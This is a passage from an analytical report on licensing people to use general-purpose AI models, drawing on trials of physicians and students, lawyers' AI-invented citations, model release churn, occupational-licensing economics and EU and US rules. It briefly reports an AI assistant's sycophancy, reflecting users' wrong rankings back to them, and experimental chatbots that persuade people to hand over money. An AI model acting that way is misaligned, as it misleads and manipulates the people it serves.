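An earlier trial by the same team reported much better results for trained doctors using AI. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors completed a similar set of cases after AI training. Those who could use the model averaged 71.4%, against 42.6% for those with only conventional resources, and took about the same time. Because all the doctors had again been trained, the 29-point difference measures the effect of access to the model, not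 of the training.

The Pakistani trial had no untrained group using the model, and an American trial can't stand in for one because its cases and doctors were different. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that gave GPT-4 to doctors without testing any training. The 50 doctors had a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it. The Pakistani doctors gained much more, perhaps because they knew how to use the model. But they also started from a far lower score, and their 71.4% with the model is no higher than the Americans' 76%.

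In both trials, the model alone outscored the doctors using it, by 11.5 points in Pakistan and 16 in the US. The doctors must therefore have ignored or spoiled some good advice. A course that only made them more suspicious of the model could have lowered their scores.

Doctors seem to lack a way to tell which answers to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark. Beside each recommendation, they saw a numerical rating and a traffic light, which the researchers derived from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light gave them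 information about each case that no course could have supplied in advance.

A citation can make people more likely to accept a model's advice even when the advice is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians gave 736 answers, first unaided and then with a model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had been wrong accepted a correction 77% of the time when it came with a citation, compared with 34% when it didn't. But physicians who had been right kept their answer after wrong advice only 35% of the time when the advice came with a citation, compared with 92% when it didn't. A course that teaches people to look for a source will do little good, and may do some harm, unless they also open it.

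In a study by Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do. They then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Sixty-five students improved and 26 got worse. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than the remaining students did, so they noticed that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether the change was for the better. The study had no comparison group without the lecture, so the lecture's effect is unknown.

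### Comparing people with and without training

Better evidence on training comes from schools and the general public. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. The students then solved eight maths puzzles, each shown with an answer from ChatGPT. Four of these answers were wrong.

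The students accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers. Those who had read the longer text accepted 48.7% and the others 55.9%, a gap that could easily be due to chance with so few people. The one clear effect of the longer text was that its readers rejected more of the *correct* answers, 36.8% against 19.1% in the other group. Across all eight puzzles, the readers judged correctly about 57% of the time and the comparison group about 63%. The longer text seems to have made students more sceptical of the answers without helping them tell right ones from wrong ones.

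Students spent only about four minutes on the longer text, so the result is weak evidence that a proper course would not help. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier experiments in which a short text reduced reliance on bad AI advice, though with other kinds of AI system. Their own sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

A longer, more practical lesson did better. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, ran a two-hour workshop in a French school for pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned why language models make mistakes and discussed faulty answers. They then practised in small groups, predicting whether a prompt would work, trying it, judging the response and revising the prompt if necessary. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and nobody told the pupils that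 three of the six prompts left out important information.

Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for pupils who did not attend. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, but their final marks were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

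The researchers compared 76 pupils who attended the workshop with 40 others. Which classes attended depended on the school timetable, so one group may already have been better at science. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Even so, the differences in behaviour are large for a two-hour lesson, and they were observed rather than self-reported.

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested whether training helps people resist persuasion by a chatbot. In their online tutorial, learners take the model's place in simplified versions of its training stages, where they predict the next word, imitate example answers and choose between responses to earn a reward. The researchers randomly assigned American adults to the tutorial or to a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to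 extract money for no stated cause, or steered them towards a featured hotel. The analysis covers 274 people.

The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the tutorial than after the video. In terms of probability, a chatbot that persuaded half of the people who watched the video would persuade about 37% of those who took the tutorial. The estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction in odds could be close to zero or well over half. Resistance is also not always an improvement, since one of the three chatbots was raising money for Save the Children. Tutorial users may have discriminated between requests. Among people who paid, they gave more on average to the charity than video watchers did ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61).

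A smaller experiment examined *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to go along with what its user thinks. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. People who began with a poor ranking got poorer advice, because the assistant tended to reflect their own ideas back. The participants then received either general lessons in prompting or lessons aimed at sycophancy, and tried again. The intervention reduced the direct copying of wrong rankings but did not stop errors from passing into the advice. These results are preliminary.

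Training can fail to help. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants GPT-4 for a business problem chosen because it was beyond the model's ability. Consultants who used the model did worse than those who worked without it, even when they had been trained to use it. Models have since become far more capable, so a current one might solve the same problem. But teaching people to get good results from a model may still encourage them to use it where it performs badly.

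### Does the training carry over to new tasks?

The French pupils and the American adults practised during their training and saw the results immediately, while the Estonian students only read. Practice may well explain the difference, but none of these studies compared it with reading on the same task, and the tasks required different skills.

A French pupil did not need to know much science to see that a prompt omitted a fact printed on the exercise sheet, and an adult could notice that a chatbot was asking for money. The doctors needed medical knowledge to recognise a wrong diagnosis. The Estonian puzzles fall in between, because a patient reader could see the mistakes. In one of them, ChatGPT's output gave an object's weight as minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students still accepted the answer. The evidence that training helps is therefore much stronger for how people conduct a conversation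 with a model, such as what they ask and whether they ask again, than for whether they can recognise a wrong answer.

People who use a general-purpose model need skills that carry over to tasks their training never covered. Clerc and colleagues offer the most encouraging result, because their workshop's exercises and the test covered different subjects. The pupils evidently learned a habit and not just a set of answers. Fan and colleagues' tutorial also seemed to work in three situations that participants had not practised, although it did include examples of persuasive and manipulative messages.

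The pupils moved from one set of school exercises to another within two days, and the adults used the persuasive chatbot in the same session as the tutorial. Neither study tested whether people trained on one kind of task, such as reviewing contracts, could apply the training to a scan or a piece of code, or whether the effects lasted six months. Asking a follow-up question is useful for almost any request, so it is reasonable to expect that habit to carry over to other subjects. But judging whether the second answer is better than the first usually requires knowledge of the subject. An office worker who had attended the French workshop might ask the chatbot a sensible second question about a scan and still not know which of its two readings to believe.

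Knowledge of the subject does give some protection against wrong suggestions. In a mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists read images with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestions were correct, inexperienced and very experienced readers both rated about 80% of the images correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for the inexperienced readers and 45.5% for the very experienced ones.

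That protection may also fade, as airline pilots' manual skills can. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI detection, and in 22.4% of examinations done without AI in the three months afterwards. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients.

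### Overconfidence and the lack of a good test

A study led by Aalto University in Finland gives employers reason to doubt that staff with more AI literacy will know when to ask for help. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. They scored three points higher than people normally do, but overestimated their scores by four points. Participants with higher AI literacy judged their performance less accurately. A second experiment with 452 people replicated the findings.

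This correlation doesn't show that teaching people about AI makes them overconfident. Confident people may take more interest in AI or rate their own AI literacy more generously. The correlation is still a problem for any rule that relies on users to notice when a task is beyond their competence. The person an office treats as its AI expert may be the least likely to check with a specialist. Most participants asked ChatGPT only once per problem, often by pasting in the question, so they had little chance to discover a mistake.

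Researchers can't easily measure who is AI-literate. Fan and colleagues used a ten-item questionnaire on which people rate themselves. Scores averaged 55.2 out of 70 after the tutorial and 51.4 after the video, so the tutorial's users felt more capable. Clerc and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between pupils' questionnaire scores and their marks on the science problems. The scores also didn't reliably predict how pupils behaved with the chatbot. Nobody had formally validated that questionnaire for their age group, so it may have been a poor instrument. Either way, an employer who gave it to staff would learn almost nothing about how they use a chatbot.

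Interface advised against certificates but recognised that employers have no validated test to use instead. Such a test would have to involve watching people use a model that is sometimes wrong, and count both the wrong answers they accept and the right answers they reject. A test that counted only accepted wrong answers would give full marks to someone who rejected every answer, even though that person would get no use out of a good model. It would also have scored the readers in Puppart and Aru's study slightly above their classmates, although they did slightly worse overall.

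The test would also go out of date. The puzzles in the Estonian study relied on blunders that GPT-4o made in 2024, and current models make them far less often. When errors are rare, users get little practice at catching them and have better grounds for trusting the model, so a test in which half the answers are wrong may not predict what people do at work. An examiner could include a smaller share of wrong answers, but would then need a longer test to identify people who miss them. The errors would also have to come from a particular subject, which brings back the problem of choosing the tasks.

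### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers are a natural test case for professional licensing. They have passed exams and owe duties to courts and clients whatever tools they use, and they can be suspended or lose their licence for breaching those duties. A language model asked for legal authorities may invent a case or a quotation, but any lawyer knows how to catch this error by looking up the source.

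The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) explains how lawyers' existing duties, including competence, apply to generative AI (GAI). It sets no exam and lists no approved uses. Managing lawyers must set clear policies on what their firm permits. The amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", in a passage quoted by Vaquill AI, a legal data company. The lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for it, even if a product made for lawyers supplied the citation. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found error rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools.

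*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin, lists rulings worldwide in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, usually a fake citation. It also includes some rulings where AI use was only alleged. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions at the end of December 2025. By 10 October 2026 there were 2,184.

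Vaquill AI counted 1,492 decisions from the United States in the data. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves, 587 involved lawyers, and a few involved experts, judges or others. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Hundreds of licensed professionals have therefore made a mistake their training equipped them to avoid, most of them long after the first cases made the news. The true number must be higher, since the database includes only filings that a court noticed and wrote about. Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite courts' standing orders, formal ethics opinions and courses for practising lawyers.

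The number of rulings doesn't show how *often* lawyers make the mistake, because nobody knows how many filings they prepared with AI. If AI-assisted filings grew tenfold between 2025 and 2026, lawyers became far more careful, even though the number of rulings went up. If such filings hardly grew, lawyers became more careless, unless judges and opposing lawyers got better at spotting fakes. For the same reason, a rise in rulings doesn't prove the courses failed.

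The count also cannot show whether having a licence makes people use AI more safely. *The New Pro Se* (2026), an analysis of about 2.8 million US federal filings, found that around 17% of civil plaintiffs have represented themselves since generative AI became widely available, up from 11%. If the share is similar across the courts, people without lawyers are a small minority of litigants, yet they account for 59% of the American entries in Charlotin's database. Lawyers may check AI output more carefully, or they may use AI less. The same analysis estimates that AI was used in 13.9% of recent self-represented complaints, in two categories of case and excluding standard forms, but without a matching figure for lawyers, these explanations cannot be separated. Many people who represent themselves also lack access to the commercial databases lawyers use to look up cases, as *Who Checks the Citations?*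 (2026) points out, so part of any advantage may come from lawyers' subscriptions rather than their licences.

One Delaware case comes close to a direct test of training, though it involves a single lawyer. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (July 2026), the judge Lori Will addressed a brief that contained AI-generated errors. According to Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer who signed the brief chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 of its employees had completed training in AI ethics. The lawyer used an AI search tool to condense the arguments, left the citations to a junior colleague and a paralegal, and filed the brief without checking the citations. The brief cited real cases but contained some false quotations. When the other side complained, the lawyer filed a corrected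 version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions.

The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally. It declined to order more training, which it considered redundant for someone who had taken several courses and led the firm's own training. The lawyer plainly knew that AI invents things but did not act on that knowledge. Clerc and colleagues' workshop may have worked because pupils practised acting on the problems they noticed. The lawyer's firm avoided a penalty, largely because of its policy and training records. Employers therefore have a reason to run courses whether or not the courses change employees' behaviour.

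Penalties vary widely. Vaquill AI found that courts had imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 American decisions involving lawyers, about a fifth. Where the data record a sum of money, the median is $3,000 and the largest is $110,204. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined the lawyers in one case $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months, adding that it might have been more lenient if they had been open about using AI. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York judge who ended a case over false citations and later ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed them. Some judges also order training. After a prosecutor's filings included invented cases, Georgia's supreme court banned the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and required 12 hours of further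 legal education.

*Who Checks the Citations?* reports that courts have raised the penalties because they found that lighter ones did not deter people, and it calls sanctions reactive and unevenly applied. The effect of the heavier penalties is as uncertain as the error rate. But lawyers have more to lose than an office worker who pastes a chatbot's answer into a report, because their livelihood depends on a good reputation. Doctors may be starting to face similar consequences. Sánchez relays a report that England's health service has received its first negligence claims in which AI may have played a part, and that the doctors' regulator has received complaints about misuse.

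Court filings are also a setting where a professional licence should be more likely than usual to show a benefit. Lawyers are trained for the task, anyone with a legal database can check a citation in minutes, and the other side has a strong incentive to do so. By contrast, when an office worker's chatbot misreads a scan or puts a bad clause in a supplier contract, nobody is paid to look for the mistake.

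## Which conditions for a working licence does a general-purpose model break?

Driving licences reduce harm because five conditions roughly hold. A car handles much as it did when the driver passed the test. Driving is one bounded activity. Instructors know what usually causes accidents and can teach learners to avoid it. People who pass the test tend to drive more safely than people who would fail it. The police can stop unlicensed drivers. A licence can still be worth having if one of these conditions is only partly met, but a general-purpose model weakens all five, to very different degrees.

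### Will the model be the same next month?

Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts the flagship models released by seven large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They released 8 in 2023, 12 in 2024 and 24 in 2025. In the first half of 2026 they released 23, or about one every eight days.

An employer with a single chatbot has fewer changes to follow, but still many. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record new models, retirements or changes in behaviour on twelve days between 10 January and 18 March. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects such notices, reports that OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on 9 July and plans to retire it from ordinary chats on 23 December, less than six months later.

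Users can easily miss a change when the name on the screen stays the same. On 10 January OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned before answering. It also mistakenly reduced the reasoning time in the Extended setting, which people choose for more thorough reasoning, and did not restore it until 4 February. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* explains that an August update changed the model for everyday chats but not in the Work and Codex products, so one name covered two versions. On 29 October OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on free accounts. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the old version until they reached their message limit, when ChatGPT could switch them to a model with the update, so an office worker on either plan could get answers from two different models in an afternoon.

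Trainers have a smaller problem than the number of changes suggests, because many of the notices concern tone, speed or availability. Someone who has learned to open a cited source doesn't have to relearn that when a chatbot becomes less flattering. Lessons like this, which apply to every model, can last much longer than advice about one product, such as which requests it handles badly or which setting to choose. A rule tied to one product, like a pilot's type rating, therefore fails for a chatbot, and the 737 MAX showed what can happen when training doesn't keep up with software.

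A company can partly fix this by building its own tool on a developer's API, the interface that lets outside software use the model. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October, it did not change API access. A company that uses the API can often choose when to move to a new model and brief its staff first. A small firm with ordinary subscriptions usually has to take the new model when it arrives.

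### Is using a chatbot one activity?

The best argument for licensing people to use AI is that a licence doesn't have to list everything its holder will do. The licensing authority doesn't ask drivers what trips they will make, and the broad professions are also licensed without a list of tasks.

The purpose of a trip hardly changes what can go wrong on the road. A driver taking a cake to a wedding and a driver taking a patient to hospital can both hit a cyclist, and both avoid it by looking, braking and keeping their distance. With a chatbot, though, the task determines most of what can go wrong, and no single skill prevents both a bad contract clause and a misread scan. Doctors and lawyers are closer to drivers in this respect, because each profession relies on one body of knowledge, even for cases nobody listed in advance.

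Some dangers are the same whatever the task. An employee can paste confidential records into a chatbot during any task, and an agent asked to tidy a folder can delete the wrong files whether the folder holds contracts or code. A general licence could reasonably cover what data to share, what an agent may access or change, and when to stop and ask a specialist. That syllabus would be short, and it would omit most of what makes an answer right or wrong. Handling the tool is therefore a bounded activity, as a working licence requires, but judging its output is not. An employer can limit the range of outputs to judge by installing products that accept only one kind of request, but the general licence then becomes a task-specific rule.

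### Can instructors teach people where models fail?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The Google team kept a starting question only if people could answer it without expertise, a failure would look absurd, and at least one of five models available that spring got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then used each starting question as the basis for a family of four closely related questions.

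On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and related questions, they averaged 86%, with individual scores from about 81% to 92%. Given several tries, all five could solve every family of related questions, so they were able to answer correctly but didn't do so reliably. The team chose questions that had tripped up some model, so these figures exaggerate how often a good model fails on ordinary easy requests.

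For someone designing a course, inconsistency is a more awkward problem than errors. A driver who has braked safely on a dry road can expect the car to brake the same way tomorrow, but a warehouse worker who sees a chatbot correctly count the pallets in one photo has learned fairly little about how it will do on the next. Trying a tool out before relying on it, as new users are often advised to do, is therefore less useful than it sounds, especially with the less reliable models. The gap between what a model could do given several tries and what it did every time ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent of the 18 models to 80.1 points for the least consistent.

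The errors fall into patterns that instructors can teach. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models longer to reason helped far less there than it did with text. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a harder test of vision, accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%. Different models also tend to fail for the same reason. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts at visual reasoning by cause and found that when at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of those models shared the same cause of failure.

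An instructor can therefore tell staff not to rely on a chatbot to count things in a picture, and that advice will probably still apply if the supplier changes. More detailed advice may not still apply. In *HumanSightBench*, for example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did worse than Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colours, despite being stronger overall.

At work, the more dangerous errors are in subjects the user doesn't know, where a wrong answer reads as smoothly as a right one. This is the best reason to doubt that one licence could cover every subject. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reviews experiments in which people who searched with a language model tended to accept its first answer, even on hard questions where it was often wrong. People who mainly used chatbots were also more confident, even when their accuracy was low, and several explained that the answers "sounded reasonable". A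 licence can't supply the knowledge of contracts or scans that would help a user notice such errors.

Supporters can reply that checking is a habit, and a course can teach it without teaching every subject. Clerc and colleagues, whose workshop made French pupils more careful with a chatbot, suggest that pupils may already know how to question an explanation but don't think to do so when it sounds fluent and confident. If so, a course only has to prompt people to use a skill they already have, which is a much smaller job than teaching them law.

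The habit has limits, though. In the Estonian experiment by Puppart and Aru, students who spent longer on ChatGPT's wrong answers accepted fewer of them, but students who spent longer on its right answers rejected more of them. These are correlations in a small sample, but they fit the other evidence that caution alone doesn't show people which answers to doubt. Instructors in a general course can explain the failures that come from how models work and teach people to look things up, but they can't do much about errors that only a specialist would notice.

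### Would a test predict safe use?

Employers have no validated test of how safely someone uses a model, but researchers are learning more about what such a test should measure. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that recorded how people worked with a model whose responses contained planted misinformation, which imitated natural faults such as hallucinations and outdated facts. People who accepted little of the misinformation tended to read the task carefully at the start, check the response and then work more independently, while those who accepted a lot kept going back to what the model had written.

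An examiner could watch whether people check a model's output, much as a driving examiner watches whether a learner checks the mirrors. A driving test works with this method because mirrors matter on every journey and an hour on the road is a fair sample of driving. With a general-purpose model, the checks needed vary by task, and an office worker who carefully checks a sales report may not know what to check in a scan. People are also likely to be more careful than usual when they know an examiner is watching. Researchers do not yet know whether people who check carefully on one kind of task accept fewer errors on another. The condition that a test predict safe use therefore fails for now. Research could change that, probably sooner for a known set of tasks than for general use.

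Until then, a certificate could give false reassurance. Puppart and Aru asked students how much better informed they felt about using ChatGPT wisely after reading about it. Those who had read the longer text averaged 3.42 out of 4, compared with 2.77 for the others, but they were no better at telling ChatGPT's right answers from its wrong ones. Similarly, the Finnish study found that more AI-literate people judged their own performance less accurately. A certificate would appear to confirm the holder's confidence, and a manager might then stop reviewing the holder's work. An employer can avoid this by reviewing everyone's work as before, but it then gets less for the money it spent on certificates.

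### Can anyone stop people who have no licence?

An employer can withhold a company account from untrained staff, but it has much less control over personal accounts on their phones, and people can use ChatGPT without signing in. Even very capable models reach the public quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework. 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI first gave access to a limited set of organisations but planned to extend it to every Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscriber over the following days.

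Developers can restrict access to a model when they want to. Releasebot lists a life sciences model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, that OpenAI offers only to approved organisations and to authorised users within them. Developers can therefore restore this condition for particular models, as long as they keep those models on their own computers. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, no developer or licensing body can easily stop them from using it.

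A rule for deployers would also leave out consumers, by design. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that people may rely too heavily on models for emotional support, relationship advice and companionship. A workplace course would barely cover these uses. Defenders of a workplace rule can fairly answer that safety law often treats work and home differently, and that organisations can hurt many outsiders at once. The rule would still miss most use of ChatGPT's consumer accounts, because that use is personal.

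A licence also wouldn't stop people who mean harm, and the course might even make a fraudster more skilled. That isn't a reason to reject a rule meant to prevent accidents, just as we keep driving licences even though they don't stop criminals from using cars. But it does affect what the course should teach. Lessons on checking answers and knowing when to stop would help a fraudster less than lessons on getting the most convincing text out of a model, though employers who pay for training will probably want both.

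### What economists have found about licensing

Licensing laws affect nearly 30% of American workers, across more than 1,100 occupations, according to NBER's *Consumers Value Reviews and Prices More Than They Do Licenses*. The laws' effects are hard to measure because licensed occupations differ from unlicensed ones in many other ways. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2023) addressed this by studying occupations that some states license and others don't.

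Kleiner and Soltas found that licensing raised wages and working hours but reduced the number of people employed. For each extra dollar customers paid, the value they placed on the work rose by about 80 cents, so licensing seems to have improved quality, or at least customers' confidence in it. Higher wages made up for only 60% of what the required training cost workers. Overall, licensing eliminated 12% of the occupation's surplus, which is the benefit that workers and customers get from the trade beyond what it costs them. The effects looked better in occupations where licensing is more common, which may mean that states tend to agree on licensing the work where it helps most.

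*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studied a large online platform for home improvement. The platform added a verified licence to tradespeople's profiles at effectively random times, so the researchers could isolate the licence's effect on hiring. It made essentially no difference to whom customers hired, according to Stanford News' *The value of occupational licensing dims in the online world*. Customers paid attention to reviews and prices instead. Stricter state licensing rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with more satisfied customers. Satisfaction is an imperfect measure of safety, since customers can't review faulty wiring hidden behind a wall. Similarly, they may not notice a mistake that a chatbot put in their contract, or even know that anyone used a chatbot, so reviews are a poor substitute for competence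 there.

These studies concern permission to enter an occupation, so their figures don't apply to an AI licence, which would control a tool that people use in most occupations. The kinds of harm would probably be similar, but instead of losing jobs, some people would give up a useful tool or wait months for a course. If untrained doctors would gain even a third of the 29 points that trained doctors gained from a model in one of the Pakistani trials, a licence that kept it from them would cause some patients to miss a correct diagnosis.

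The cost would burden small firms most. A large company can write a course once and spread the expense over thousands of staff, while a furniture maker with 40 employees has to buy one and replace it as the models change. A government could remove much of this expense by publishing a free course, because a general licence would require the same lessons at every firm, though the furniture maker would still lose its employees' time.

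### Would a better model do more than training?

Money and attention that go into training staff could go into better models instead. A simple calculation gives a rough comparison of the two. Suppose the staff of a large organisation receive 10,000 answers a week from a general-purpose model, and 2% of them, or 200, are seriously wrong. The number that go uncaught is the number of wrong answers multiplied by the share of them that users accept. The table starts with a share of 52.1%, which Puppart and Aru measured.

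| | Seriously wrong answers a week | Share accepted | Number that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 200 | 52.1% | 104 |
| Training | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| A model with half the errors | 100 | 52.1% | 52 |
| Both | 100 | 40% | 40 |

Only the 52.1% was measured. The 10,000 answers, the 2%, the fall to 40% and the halving of errors are assumptions. The first two don't affect the ranking, because doubling either doubles every number in the last column. The ranking depends on the size of the two improvements, a 23% cut in acceptance from training and a 50% cut in errors from the better model. The 23% is at least plausible, since it matches the proportional drop in the French workshop, although those pupils were accepting incomplete prompts rather than wrong answers.

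The starting share is uncertain too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two best guesses on questions where its confidence was low adopted its suggestion in 61% of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. At 61%, 122 errors would get through at first and 61 with the better model, while training that lowered acceptance to 40% would again leave 80. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of quizzes that students took with ChatGPT's help, found that students followed wrong advice in only about 4% of attempts. That figure can't replace the 52.1%, because it is a share of all attempts, including those in which the advice was right.

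Training would let fewer errors through than the new model if it cut acceptance of errors below 26%, or if the new model reduced errors by less than 23%. The same would be true if people trusted the new model so much that they accepted more than 80% of its remaining errors, which could happen if the developer had removed the blunders that users were most likely to spot. If people used the new model for over 15,400 answers a week instead of 10,000, more errors would also get through than with training alone, though the organisation would get more work out of it.

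The table doesn't count the correct answers that staff wrongly reject because of training. If a course raised the rejection rate for correct answers by 18 percentage points, as the longer text did in the Estonian study, staff would reject over 1,700 more good answers each week while stopping 24 bad ones. This is probably too pessimistic, because those students faced a model that was wrong half the time, and a better course might not have the same effect. Even so, at an error rate of 2%, a small increase in needless suspicion can easily waste more time than the training saves. A better model doesn't have this drawback, but an employer can't halve the errors in a model that another company trains. It can book a course next week, or switch to a better model if one is on sale.

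The calculation also treats every serious error as equally bad. Suppose that 5 of the 200 are misread scans that could leave someone badly hurt, and that each of the others causes a day's rework. A half-hour lesson persuading staff never to ask the chatbot about scans might then prevent more harm than halving errors of every kind, even if staff still accepted half of the other errors.

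## Can the duty attach to the task or the organisation instead of the person?

An employer doesn't need to know everything staff use a chatbot for to teach them never to ask it about scans, because that lesson concerns a single task. A competence rule could likewise require the deployer to train people for each task once it knew they were using AI for it. Nobody would then have to list every use beforehand or hold a general licence to use chatbots.

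### Training when a task appears

Under this kind of rule, which could be called *task-triggered competence*, an employer gives staff an assistant and a short list of requests they must not make without permission, such as ranking job applicants. It then records any task that becomes regular or consequential. A task is regular if, say, a team makes the same sort of request every week, and consequential if a mistake could make someone lose money, health, work or a legal right. The employer can record a regular but harmless task once somebody notices it. It must record a consequential task before anyone relies on the answer, even if the task comes up only once a year, because otherwise staff might not be trained until after someone had been harmed.

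The record states what staff ask the model to do, who could suffer from a mistake, what a wrong answer would look like, who knows enough to spot one, and how they check. A manager can then compare the record with what the people doing the work know. A solicitor who reviews contracts with a chatbot may need only half an hour of training on how the chatbot tends to behave, while an office worker doing the same review probably needs to pass the contract to a solicitor.

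The employer reviews the record when the task changes, the vendor changes the model, or the assistant gains access to new tools or data. New access is easy to overlook because staff may still type the same request, but an assistant that can pay a refund needs different checks from one that only drafts the refund letter. Vendors change models too often for the employer to retrain staff each time, but it could keep a set of past cases with known answers, test each new version on them, and retrain staff only if the results differ.

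### Assessing the use before it starts

Article 27 of the AI Act already follows part of this procedure. It applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before they first use most kinds of high-risk system, they must assess its impact on fundamental rights. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, which lists six elements:

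- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific harms they might suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority and must update the assessment when it considers that any element has changed. Most public authorities must also register the use in an EU database.

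The Article 27 assessment starts from a process and the people it affects, so it suits a general assistant better than a course about the software does. But it doesn't test anyone's competence; the oversight rule in Article 26 covers that. The authority receives a completed questionnaire but doesn't observe anyone's work. A deployer that hasn't noticed its chatbot has come into high-risk use won't complete the assessment.

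These duties begin in December 2027, so nobody yet knows how well they work. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), describes what organisations did without them. FRA conducted 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in fields such as policing, recruitment and public benefits. None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly considered data protection, technical faults, and legal or business risks, and no interviewee in education mentioned the right to education. People discussing the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. Interviewees knew more about discrimination than those in a 2020 study, but FRA found that this didn't necessarily lead to better assessments.

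The July 2026 amendment lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessments. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns that this could become a shortcut that narrows the assessment to data protection. The interviews suggest the worry is reasonable, since data protection is the part organisations already know how to do.

### What US agencies did

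The US government ties training to the task more directly. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB) known as M-25-21, sets rules for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, health or access to government services. Before using such AI, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. A colleague who wasn't involved in the AI's development must review the assessment, and an official must sign it. The agency must also monitor the AI and periodically train its operators on the particular system and how they are using it.

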